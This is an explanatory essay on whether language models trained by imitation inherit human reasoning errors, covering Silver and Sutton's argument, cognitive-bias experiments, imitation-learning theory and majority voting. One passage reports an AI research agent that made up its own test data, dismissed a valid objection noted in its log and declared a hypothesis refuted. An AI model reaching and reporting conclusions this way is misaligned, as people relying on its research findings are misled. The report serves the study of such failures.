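# Whether imitating human reasoning passes on human fallacies, and how feedback corrects them

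## The argument that imitation passes on error

Large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, get most of their abilities by imitation. Developers train them to produce what people produced in the same situation, such as the next word of an article, the steps of a worked solution or an expert's answer to a question. Human writing contains factual errors and faulty reasoning as well as knowledge, and a model trained on it may learn all three.

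In April 2025 the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton raised this worry as part of a larger case for building AI differently. Silver led the work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) at Google DeepMind, including AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play the board game Go. Sutton is one of the founders of the field and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter they wrote for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, they write that an agent (a system that takes actions towards a goal) that learns to imitate human thoughts, or even just to match the answers of human experts, "may inherit fallacious methods of thought" from that material, including flawed assumptions and biases.

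They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose that someone 5,000 years ago had built such an agent out of the thoughts and expert answers of the day. Faced with a physical problem, it might have reasoned in terms of animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things. An agent from 1,000 years ago might have explained the same problem by the will of God or the gods, one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics, and one from 50 years ago by quantum mechanics. In each period the experts would presumably have marked the agent's answer correct, since it was their own. People got beyond each way of thinking, on Silver and Sutton's account, by making hypotheses, running experiments, observing the results and revising their principles. An agent would need to do likewise. (The four cases differ a good deal in how wrong they are, and physicists still use quantum mechanics.)

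### How a language model learns

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers feed a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, an enormous collection of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the token the human author actually wrote more probable. The penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the author's token. It is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Averaged over a large corpus, the penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If nine in ten ancient authors who began a sentence with "The river floods because" went on to name an angry spirit, the network with the lowest average penalty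 gives the angry spirit a probability of nine-tenths, regardless of why rivers actually flood.

In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, which people have often written or approved. Many of these examples include a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead to an answer. Silver and Sutton write that developers have steered such steps towards human ones by prompting models to write human-like chains of thought, training them on traces of human thinking, and rewarding individual steps that match human examples.

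Another method on their list looks less like copying: the model writes its own traces, and the developers retrain it on those that end in the answer experts consider correct. The experts' judgment therefore still determines which traces are kept. If the experts of a period share a mistake, this filter keeps the traces that reach the mistaken answer and discards any that reach the true one. This is why Silver and Sutton extend their warning to agents that merely match expert answers.

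In reinforcement learning, the system tries things, and behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. The score can come from people who compare several answers and pick the one they prefer. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement because people judge the answers before seeing their consequences. The score can also come from a checkable result, such as a won game or a correct proof, which we can call "outcome training". Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, software that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules.

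Current models combine all of these stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training, the training that follows pretraining, and from extra computation when the model is used. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. Treating a current model as a pure imitator is therefore a simplification. Silver and Sutton allow for this when they write that imitation "in isolation" probably cannot reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics.

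### The premises

Silver and Sutton make their case about inherited error in a single paragraph and do not number its steps. Laid out separately, the steps are roughly these:

1. Human thoughts and expert answers contain flawed assumptions and biased methods.
2. A system that learns to imitate them tends to reproduce those flaws.
3. Nothing in the imitated material lets the system find the flaws and overturn them.
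4. In history, people overturned such methods by hypothesis, experiment and observation.
5. So an agent needs grounding in real-world data to overturn them.

Few people would dispute that human thinking contains flaws. The thought experiment illustrates this for past centuries, and it would be surprising if the present were the first period without them. The training rule supports premise 2, at least for errors that most writers share. In a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", with the implied suggestion to do the same. It is less obvious how far a model also picks up the errors of a minority, since it imitates many sources at once.

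The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the premise the essay supports least. Silver and Sutton never state it, but their conclusion does not follow without it, because an agent could manage without experiments if the imitated material were enough to expose its own errors. Sutton gave something like an argument for it in the interview, where he said that a language model's training contains no ground truth. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines whether an action was right, and someone who predicts what the world will do next can check the prediction against what happens. The next token, by contrast, is what the model itself should say, not the world's response to anything the model did.

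Patel objected that predicting a token and then adjusting to the surprise is the kind of learning Sutton was asking for. He added that models working on a math problem often write that an approach is wrong and try another. Sutton answered that a model doesn't adjust when it gets an unexpected reply.

It seems to me that this exchange leaves premise 3 open.

Sutton's point is that no term in the training formula stands for truth, so training does not force the system to correct errors. Premise 3 requires the stronger claim that nothing in the training material makes correction possible. But a large body of text contains claims that contradict one another, along with reports of what people saw and measured. A system that reasons over these might detect a contradiction even though its training never rewarded it for being right.

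Premise 4 is a claim about history, and Silver and Sutton state it strongly when they write that progress beyond each method of thought "required" interaction with the world. Someone certainly had to interact with the world, but most of the people who gave up an old theory only read about the results.

The phrase "grounding in real-world data" can be read loosely or strictly, and the difference matters for the conclusion. On the loose reading, the data only has to come from the world, so a library of laboratory reports would qualify. On the strict reading, the agent must act and observe the consequences for itself. Silver and Sutton begin with the loose wording, but a few sentences later they write that agents "must actively engage with the world". The historical premise supports the loose reading much better than the strict one. Silver and Sutton also concede in a footnote that experience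 and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

Following the strict reading would also be expensive. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reported on a panel in Heidelberg where the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning should work well where experiments are fast and practically free, as in Go. Experiments on a physical system take time and money. Another panellist, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, gave the example of steering protons around the Large Hadron Collider, where one wrong move by a learning system would melt the beam pipe. The expense and risk don't refute the argument, since something can be necessary despite them, but they limit how much error an agent could correct in this way.

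Premise 5 is more plausible for empirical questions than for mathematics. Sutton told Patel that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning about the physical world, where one has to discover the consequences. AlphaProof learned from a proof checker, without observing nature.

Silver and Sutton also argue that human data limits an agent's ability, and this limit could exist even if every sentence in the training data were true. Readers can easily confuse this argument with the one about error. Silver and Sutton write that high-quality human data is running out and that existing data cannot contain theorems or technologies that no one has yet discovered. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents this as the essay's central argument, that the data must keep improving along with the agent and only the agent's own experience can provide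 such data.

### From "may inherit" to "will become"

Silver and Sutton begin the paragraph with what an agent "may inherit" and end it with a much stronger claim, that an agent without grounding "will become an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however sophisticated it is.

Later versions of the argument mostly keep its strong form. In an April 2026 interview with WIRED, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver imagined releasing a language model in a world where everyone believed the Earth was flat. He said that if the model couldn't interact with the real world, it would remain a flat-earther even if it kept improving its own code. The Decoder's summary of the essay, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, drops the "may" and says that imitating human reasoning "bakes in human errors and biases". *Echo* (2026), a paper on training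 agents from user interactions, treats as settled in its related-work section that reliance on human data limits agents to their demonstrators' capabilities.

Investors have backed a stronger view. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Kahn's (2026) *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* reported that it was worth $5 billion. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the venture firm Sequoia, describes the company's planned system with the words "No pre-training. No imitation." The argument about inherited error implies only that imitation needs a supplement, and AlphaProof itself began with human proofs. Researchers also disagree about the strong view. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic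 and OpenAI, still think language models can go a long way.

A single example would prove the weak claim, that an agent may inherit a fallacious method. Proving the strong claim, that every ungrounded agent will become an echo chamber, would require ruling out all the other routes to correction. The error would have to be so widespread in the record that no dissenting source could correct it. The observations already on record would have to be too few to expose it, even to a system that reasoned about them well. And later training without contact with the world, such as practice on logic and proofs, would have to leave it in place. Silver and Sutton mean the strong claim to cover agents of any sophistication, so failures in current models can support it but cannot establish it.

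Silver's flat-earth example would be much stronger if the society had recorded no evidence that the Earth is round. Aristotle argued for a round Earth from the curved edge of its shadow on the Moon during an eclipse, and from the way the visible stars change as a traveller goes north or south. Flat-earthers could have recorded both observations without drawing his conclusion. A model that learned from their writings might also fail to draw it, but that would be a failure of reasoning, which might be corrected without a new experiment.

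### The record also contains the corrections

The main objection is that a model built today differs from the agents in the thought experiment. The agent of 5,000 years ago had only animist sources, while a present-day corpus also contains the arguments against animism and the experiments that led physicists from one theory to the next, along with statistics textbooks, catalogues of fallacies, retractions, and instructions for running a controlled trial. On this view, a model that imitates human thought at its best also imitates how people test their beliefs, so it learns ways to correct errors from the same corpus that contains them.

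Patel made a related point in his interview with Sutton, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. No individual in the Arctic could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it is safe to eat. People found out what worked through trial and error over many generations, so a new hunter who begins by imitating the elders copies methods that have already been tested. Patel proposed something similar for AI, in which imitation gives the model reasonable first attempts, some of which succeed, and training on experience can build on the successes.

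Sutton accepted the account of seal hunting but called imitation a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning. He granted that starting with human knowledge and adding experience later isn't bad in principle, but said it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this happens because researchers get locked into the approach that relies on human knowledge. His objection is a prediction about research programmes, and it doesn't show that a model with human knowledge in it can't correct an error.

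A better reply to the opposing argument is that a correction can be available and still go unused. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI research agent that declared a hypothesis refuted because no model scored above 85% on test data the agent had made up. In its log, the agent raised the right objection, that the artificial data might be harder than real data, but it dismissed the objection for reasons unrelated to difficulty and kept its wrong conclusion. An earlier version of the agent's own data had produced a score of 100%. This single case was chosen to illustrate a type of failure and doesn't show how common that failure is.

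The opposing thought is also weaker for errors that no one has noticed yet. For those errors, the record contains the method of testing and perhaps some neglected observations, but no finished correction for a model to imitate. If the neglected observations are not enough, someone or something has to make new ones.

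## What counts as a fallacy

Silver and Sutton use "fallacious" for several kinds of mistake. We need to separate at least four kinds of error before asking which ones a model would inherit or what would correct them.

- An invalid inference is a step of reasoning whose conclusion does not follow from its premises, whatever the subject. An example is "If it rained, the grass is wet; it did not rain; so the grass is dry." Someone may have left a sprinkler on.
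- A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not affect it. Samuels and Stich (2015), in *Irrationality*, describe an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most subjects chose a programme that would certainly save 200 over a gamble with the same average result. When the experimenters described the same certain outcome as 400 deaths, most subjects preferred the gamble.
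- A false factual belief is a mistaken claim about the world, such as the belief that the Earth is flat. A person can arrive at one by reasoning perfectly well from bad information.
- A superseded theory is one that was once well supported and that scientists later replaced. It may still be accurate within limits, as Newton's mechanics is.

In everyday speech, "fallacy" often means a false belief that many people hold. Scholars of the subject mostly reserve the word for bad arguments. The working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* is an argument that seems better than it really is. That includes some valid arguments. Someone who begs the question, for example, assumes the conclusion among the premises, so the conclusion follows, but the argument gives no reason to believe it. This report uses "fallacy" to mean a method of inference that does not support the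 conclusions people draw by it. Invalid inferences count, and so do biases when they govern how someone reasons from evidence, but a false belief or an old theory is not a fallacy merely because it is wrong.

### Two fallacies worked through

The best-known experiment on fallacious reasoning concerns a fictional woman called Linda. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second answer.

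It cannot be correct if "probable" has its mathematical meaning. Write T for "Linda is a bank teller" and F for "Linda is active in the feminist movement". Every bank teller either is or isn't a feminist, so

P(T) = P(T and F) + P(T and not F).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(T and F) can never exceed P(T). This is the conjunction rule, and breaking it in a direct comparison is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well Linda fits each description and report the fit as a probability. When they had one group rank eight statements about Linda by resemblance and others rank them by probability, the average rankings correlated at 0.98.

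The researchers tried to eliminate the error, but 57% of subjects still made it when the first option was reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement," and 56% made it when asked which option they would bet on. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the share fell to 36%.

Subject expertise helped less. Tversky and Kahneman gave practising physicians cases such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% of the rankings put a combination of a typical and an atypical symptom above the atypical symptom alone. This matters for the imitation argument because Silver and Sutton's warning includes expert answers, and these physicians were answering questions in their own field.

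Base-rate neglect, the other standard example, also occurs in medicine. A base rate is how common something is before we consider any particular evidence. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, posed a problem about breast cancer screening in which 1% of women have the disease, 90% of women with it test positive, and 9% of women without it also test positive. How likely is it that a woman who tests positive has cancer?

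Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9%.

The result is easier to see by counting people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive. So about 98 women test positive, and 9 of them have cancer. When Gigerenzer put the question to 160 gynaecologists, 60% said the chance was between 80% and 90%. That is close to the test's 90% detection rate, which is the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, not the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Another 19% said 1%, as if a positive result made cancer no more likely.

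### Silver and Sutton's own examples

None of Silver and Sutton's four historical cases resembles Linda or the mammogram.

Animism and theistic explanation are frameworks, or broad assumptions about what sorts of cause exist, and they don't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. A person can reason validly from false premises within one: if the river floods whenever its spirit is angry, and the spirit is angry, then the river will flood. People can also commit fallacies within a framework. Villagers who make a sacrifice, see the water fall and conclude that the sacrifice worked have inferred a cause from mere sequence. If they explain every failed sacrifice by saying that the spirit was still angry, they have also made their belief immune to evidence, which is a faulty method by anyone's standard. But an appeal to God need not work this way. Newton attributed the arrangement of the solar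 system to God and still tested his mechanics against the motions of the planets.

Newtonian mechanics has been superseded, but its error at everyday speeds is tiny. Newton took an object's momentum to be its mass times its velocity. Einstein's special relativity multiplies this by a factor γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At low speeds, γ is very nearly 1 + v²/2c². For a car at 30 metres a second, v/c is one ten-millionth, so Newton's figure is too small by about 5 parts in 10¹⁵. An agent that had learned only Newtonian mechanics would still design sound bridges. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the true momentum is about 2.3 times Newton's figure, so a particle accelerator designed by the same agent would not work.

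Quantum mechanics doesn't belong on a list of overturned ideas, because no experiment has contradicted it. Physicists have yet to combine it with gravity in a form anyone has tested, but they have learned a great deal since the 1970s. An agent from that decade would be out of date, but lacking later knowledge doesn't make its method fallacious.

So the argument's key term, "fallacious," has two senses. The evidence that human thought contains fallacious methods comes mainly from cases like Linda, while the evidence that people needed experiments to get past their errors comes mainly from cases like Newton. Someone who used "fallacious" in one sense to show that the errors exist, and in the other to show that experiments are needed, would commit the fallacy of equivocation, which is changing a word's meaning partway through an argument.

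Silver and Sutton can reply that they wrote "flawed assumptions" as well as biases, and that Newton's belief in a single universal time was a flawed assumption. That is fair, but the argument then has to be made separately for each kind of error. It is strongest for false beliefs and superseded theories. An agent trained on the physics of 1725 would have learned Newton's laws, and logic alone could not have shown it that they fail near the speed of light. The agent may well inherit fallacies in the strict sense too, but it doesn't necessarily need data from the world to correct them.

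Inheriting Newton's mechanics does almost no harm at everyday speeds, but a medical assistant that inherited the gynaecologists' usual answer would mislead ordinary patients by a factor of about nine.

### Whether the biases are irrational

All this assumes that the people in the experiments really made mistakes, which some philosophers and psychologists have disputed. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (first published in 1981), the philosopher Cohen (2008) pointed out that the students who do badly in these experiments go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. He argued that the standards of good reasoning rest on ordinary people's intuitions. If so, experiments can show that people make slips in reasoning, as fluent speakers do in grammar, but not that their underlying competence is faulty.

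This is hard to apply to the Linda problem because people's intuitions conflict. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students the valid argument for the conjunction rule next to an argument that Linda resembles a feminist teller more, and 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing. But when they confronted 24 physicians with their own conjunction errors, the physicians did not defend their answers, and most seemed dismayed. If the intuitions that count are the ones people keep after seeing the proof, Cohen can still regard people as competent, but their original answers were errors.

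The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made the most sustained case against calling these answers irrational. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most "cognitive illusions" do not violate probability theory. *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996) gives two main reasons in the case of Linda. First, some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events, and whether one woman is a bank teller is a single event. Second, "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and listeners may take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she isn't a feminist. By his count, 20% to 50% of subjects seem to infer this. When experimenters instead ask how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, the rate of conjunction errors falls from about 85% to 20% or less.

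The point about language has some force, but it can't explain every result. In a question that didn't use the word "probable", Tversky and Kahneman asked students to bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. Any series of rolls that contains the longer sequence also contains the shorter one, so the shorter one is always the better bet. But 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer one, which has a larger share of green and looks more typical of the die. Gigerenzer answered that these errors, too, largely disappear when people judge frequencies.

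Medical problems show a similar effect. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, found that physicians reached the right answer in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw counts of patients. This is good evidence that people can reason well about chance in a helpful format. But wrong answers in the unhelpful format are still wrong, and Gigerenzer plainly regards the gynaecologists' answers of 80% to 90% that way. The two camps therefore mostly disagree about what causes the mammogram error and how to describe the people who make it, while on the Linda problem they also disagree about whether there was an error.

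Gigerenzer argues that many supposed biases are sound rules for the environments in which people use them. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he says the field is itself biased towards finding biases. One rule he defends is the recognition heuristic. People who use it to judge which of two cities is larger choose the one they have heard of. The rule ignores nearly all the relevant facts but still works well wherever large cities are talked about more.

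In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had always described such shortcuts as often useful, but that the shortcuts still produce predictable errors. They concluded from the evidence that people generally underweight base rates but do not ignore them. Kahneman later granted that Gigerenzer's rules could work in some real situations, but he called the evidence that people actually use them "thin and contested" (quoted in Collins, *Kahneman’s optimistic view of the mind*).

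An article from the Association for Psychological Science describes a review by Lejarraga and Hertwig of more than 600 experiments. They found that psychologists in the 1960s let subjects learn probabilities from experience, and mostly judged people to be decent intuitive statisticians. That judgment changed after Tversky and Kahneman introduced a new kind of experiment. People may therefore reason badly mainly about probabilities they haven't learned from experience, but Kahneman and Tversky cite a counterexample. Subjects in an experiment by Gluck and Bower diagnosed 250 patients, one at a time, and learned after each guess whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards, the subjects still neglected this base rate, estimating how often each symptom went with the rare disease as if the two diseases were equally common.

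The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed the resource-rational view, which holds that a good strategy maximises the expected value of the resulting decision minus the value of the time and effort spent reaching it. Suppose someone estimates a quantity by starting from a number at hand and adjusting it step by step. Each further step improves the estimate by less, so at some point it is sensible to stop, which leaves the final estimate biased towards the starting number. Removing that bias would take more time and effort than the added accuracy is worth.

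If this is right, a shortcut that suits a person with ten seconds and a limited memory may not suit a computer with far more time and memory. A system that copies the person's answer adopts the same compromise, even though it doesn't have the limits that made the compromise reasonable.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich takes a middle position, which Samuels and Stich describe. He agrees with Gigerenzer's side that fast, automatic thinking copes well with the problems it evolved for. But he found that subjects who give the textbook answers on many of these tasks typically score higher on the SAT, a US college admissions test, and on tests of how carefully people regulate their own thinking. This is evidence against the view that the textbook answers are the wrong standard, since that view implies that more careful and capable reasoners get these problems wrong more often. The evidence isn't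 conclusive, because the same people may just be better at guessing what an experimenter wants.

### Different errors need different corrections

The mammogram answers are wrong even on the interpretation most favourable to human reasoners, so human writing and expert judgement contain at least some fallacies that a model could learn. How to correct them depends on the kind of error.

A system that could follow the one-line derivation above would need no experiment to recognize the conjunction fallacy, because the derivation uses no facts about Linda or bank tellers. Experience could teach the same lesson, but slowly. If 5% of women like Linda were bank tellers and 4% were feminist bank tellers, betting on the second description would do worse than betting on the first in only one case out of a hundred.

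Checking an answer for base-rate neglect requires both Bayes's rule, which is a theorem, and the base rate, which someone has to measure. The 1% prevalence in the example is a fact about women in a particular region. If the true figure were 10%, the same positive test would mean a 53% chance of cancer, so someone who reasoned flawlessly from the wrong prevalence would still give patients bad advice.

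Proof cannot expose a wrong law of motion. Newton's laws are internally consistent, so only measurement could show where they fail, and only in the right places, such as the orbit of Mercury or the motion of very fast particles. An agent could have watched cars and cannonballs for centuries and found its Newtonian beliefs confirmed every time.

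## What imitation copies and what it averages out

Premise 2 says that a system trained to imitate human thinking tends to reproduce its flaws. For an ideal imitator, with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any pattern, this follows from the training rule. Suppose that in some context, such as a particular question, people write the continuation y with probability p(y), and the model gives it probability q(y). The model's average penalty is then the cross-entropy:

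H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term, H(p), is the entropy of what people write, which measures how varied their writing is. It doesn't depend on the model, so training cannot reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)], which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. So the ideal imitator gives each human answer, including the wrong ones, as often as people do.

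The rule even penalises a model for giving the right answer more often than people do. If 70% of people give a wrong answer and 30% give the right one, a model that matches those percentages has an average penalty of 0.61 (using natural logarithms), while one that gives the right answer 90% of the time has an average penalty of 1.64.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that if every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, an ideal imitator's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best of them. Imitating three experts who score 50, 60 and 70 gives a score of 60. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the demonstrators' quality as a "ceiling" that applies even to perfect imitation. But developers can take the model's most common answer instead of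 drawing answers in the same proportions as people gave them, and then its expected score need not equal the experts' average.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose 25 experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are, which has probability

Σ C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 85%, summing over k from 13 to 25.

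With 101 such experts, the figure is about 98%. But if all 25 had copied their answers from one textbook, the majority would be right only as often as the textbook.

Suppose that most people in the field hold the same mistaken belief, so that each expert has only a 30% chance of being right. The same formula gives the majority less than a 2% chance of being right, and adding experts lowers that chance further. A vote among Gigerenzer's gynaecologists would have chosen the wrong answer to the mammogram problem.

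Low individual accuracy alone doesn't cause this failure. Suppose each expert is again right 30% of the time, but their wrong answers are split evenly among ten options. Each wrong answer then gets about 7% of the votes, so the right answer is usually the most common, even though most experts are wrong.

Developers can get a similar effect from a single model by changing its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most probable outputs. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 1, nothing changes, so an error with a probability of 70% keeps it. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are squared before rescaling, and the error rises to

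0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 84%.

The table shows what happens to a right answer that starts with a probability of 30%.

| Temperature | Right answer, if all the errors are the same | Right answer, if the errors are spread over ten wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | over 99.99% |

Lowering the temperature therefore removes scattered mistakes but strengthens shared ones. In their proofs, Zhang and colleagues apply temperature to the probabilities slightly differently, which gives different figures at 0.5, but both methods pick the most common answer as the temperature approaches zero. For real text, this only approximates a vote among answers, because the temperature acts on each token separately and an answer may contain many tokens.

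### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where standard rating systems measure skill. They took about a billion human games played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained separate models on games between players rated below 1000, below 1300 and below 1500. The models learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without the rules, a picture of the board or any signal about which moves were good. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels, and it lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

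At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on chess players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At temperature 1, they had no such advantage over the players they had learned from. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. In games by the 1000 model, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is the pattern to expect if weak players usually choose reasonable moves but blunder in different ways at important moments.

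The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. Moves in the 1500 dataset were less varied, which fits this explanation. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only three datasets and the measure covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times. The theoretical result is firmer. At low temperature, a model can beat its best expert if and only if the most common answer does. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

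*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect can be large when errors are independent. The researchers generated a web of facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of it. Where an expert didn't know a fact, they replaced it with a random falsehood of the right type, such as the wrong country. They then trained the small language model GPT-2 on the experts' writing. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But the researchers had made the errors random, and they note that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

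### Whether models' own errors scatter

The same arithmetic applies when developers ask one model a question many times and keep the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. It compared Qwen3 models with themselves, since they can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's wrong answers coincided 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% of the time with it. The figure rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. But reasoning also made errors much rarer, and the share of problems on which the model was right less than half the time shrank by a factor of 2.7 on average. On the 500 mathematics problems, voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to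 a perfect score, with or without reasoning. On the other four sets of problems, it closed 16% of the gap with reasoning and 9% without.

Majority voting can make results much worse when a model consistently applies a bad rule. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested whether models could check the individual steps of mathematical solutions. On one measure, which used solutions the researchers had altered, majority voting reduced the score of the open model GPT-OSS 20B from 76% to 32%. Voting was more useful for another model after fine-tuning taught it a better way to check.

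Polling different models should help more, provided they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that they often don't. When several models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, even though 98% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The choice of models also matters. In tests of models that judge other models' answers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the most accurate majority vote mixed leading commercial models with openly available ones.

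None of these studies traces the shared errors back to human writing. A misleading question could lead several models to the same wrong option even if no person had ever made that mistake. The results still show that the chess theory's assumption that errors are independent is a poor default for language models.

### Copying answers and copying reasoning

The two kinds of training that Silver and Sutton warn about, imitating human thoughts and matching expert answers, constrain a model differently.

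A model trained only on answers can learn a fallacy without ever being shown a faulty step, because it can use any internal method that produces those answers. Suppose its training data contains hundreds of screening problems in which the experts gave the test's detection rate as the answer. Training on this data would penalize the model heavily for using Bayes's rule and hardly at all for repeating the detection rate.

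Correct answers don't guarantee a correct method either. If half the patients have the disease, the test detects 90% of cases and it wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, then the chance that a patient with a positive result is ill is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%.

This equals the detection rate, so a model trained only on problems like this one could neglect base rates and still match every answer, but it would then be badly wrong about a rare disease.

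Training on written steps gives a model a method to copy as well as a result, as when an expert counts the true and false positives to work out what a test result means. The model can also copy a bad method. If it learns "the test is 90% accurate, so the chance is 90%", it may apply the same pattern to fingerprints or fraud alerts that appear nowhere in its training data. But because the steps are written down, people can find the bad one by reading them. The Vector Institute's *Thought Cloning* describes a method that trains agents on what people think while they act as well as on what they do. The paper counts this visibility as a safety benefit, since developers can watch an agent's stated thoughts for errors and replace the faulty ones.

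### How small departures compound

Reasoning in many steps also gives an imitator chances to make mistakes that its sources did not make. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this for a learner that copies an expert's actions over T steps, as in driving a car. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses differently from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. If a single step can cost at most 1, then

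J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J(π) is the learner's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's.

The T² arises because the learner has T opportunities to depart from the expert, each with a probability of about ε, and one departure can affect nearly T later steps. After a departure, the learner may be in a situation that the expert never encountered, where the demonstrations are no guide. For instance, a driver who always stays in the middle of the road never shows a learner how to get back from the edge. In the worst case, the learner incurs the maximum loss at every step after the departure. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the extra loss could be as high as 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

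This is a worst-case limit, and better training can improve on it. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) let the learner act, asked the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, and added those answers to the training data. If ε is measured on the situations the learner reaches, and no single mistake adds more than u to the total loss, the learner's loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. When the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small, and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T.

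The quadratic growth also depends on the training rule. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that with the logarithmic penalty used to train language models, the guaranteed limit on how far the learner can fall short of the expert grows only in proportion to T, even without further questions to the expert. Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner uses one rule throughout, and that the network can represent the expert's behaviour. Human writers don't meet the first condition, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert's behaviour varies. In a small experiment with generated text, however, they found that length made little difference overall, so a long chain of imitated reasoning will not necessarily collapse.

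Compounding is also a different problem from inheriting errors, which are part of J(π*), the expert's own cost. If the learner copied the expert perfectly, ε would be zero and the compounding term would disappear, but the expert's mistakes would still count in full toward the learner's cost.

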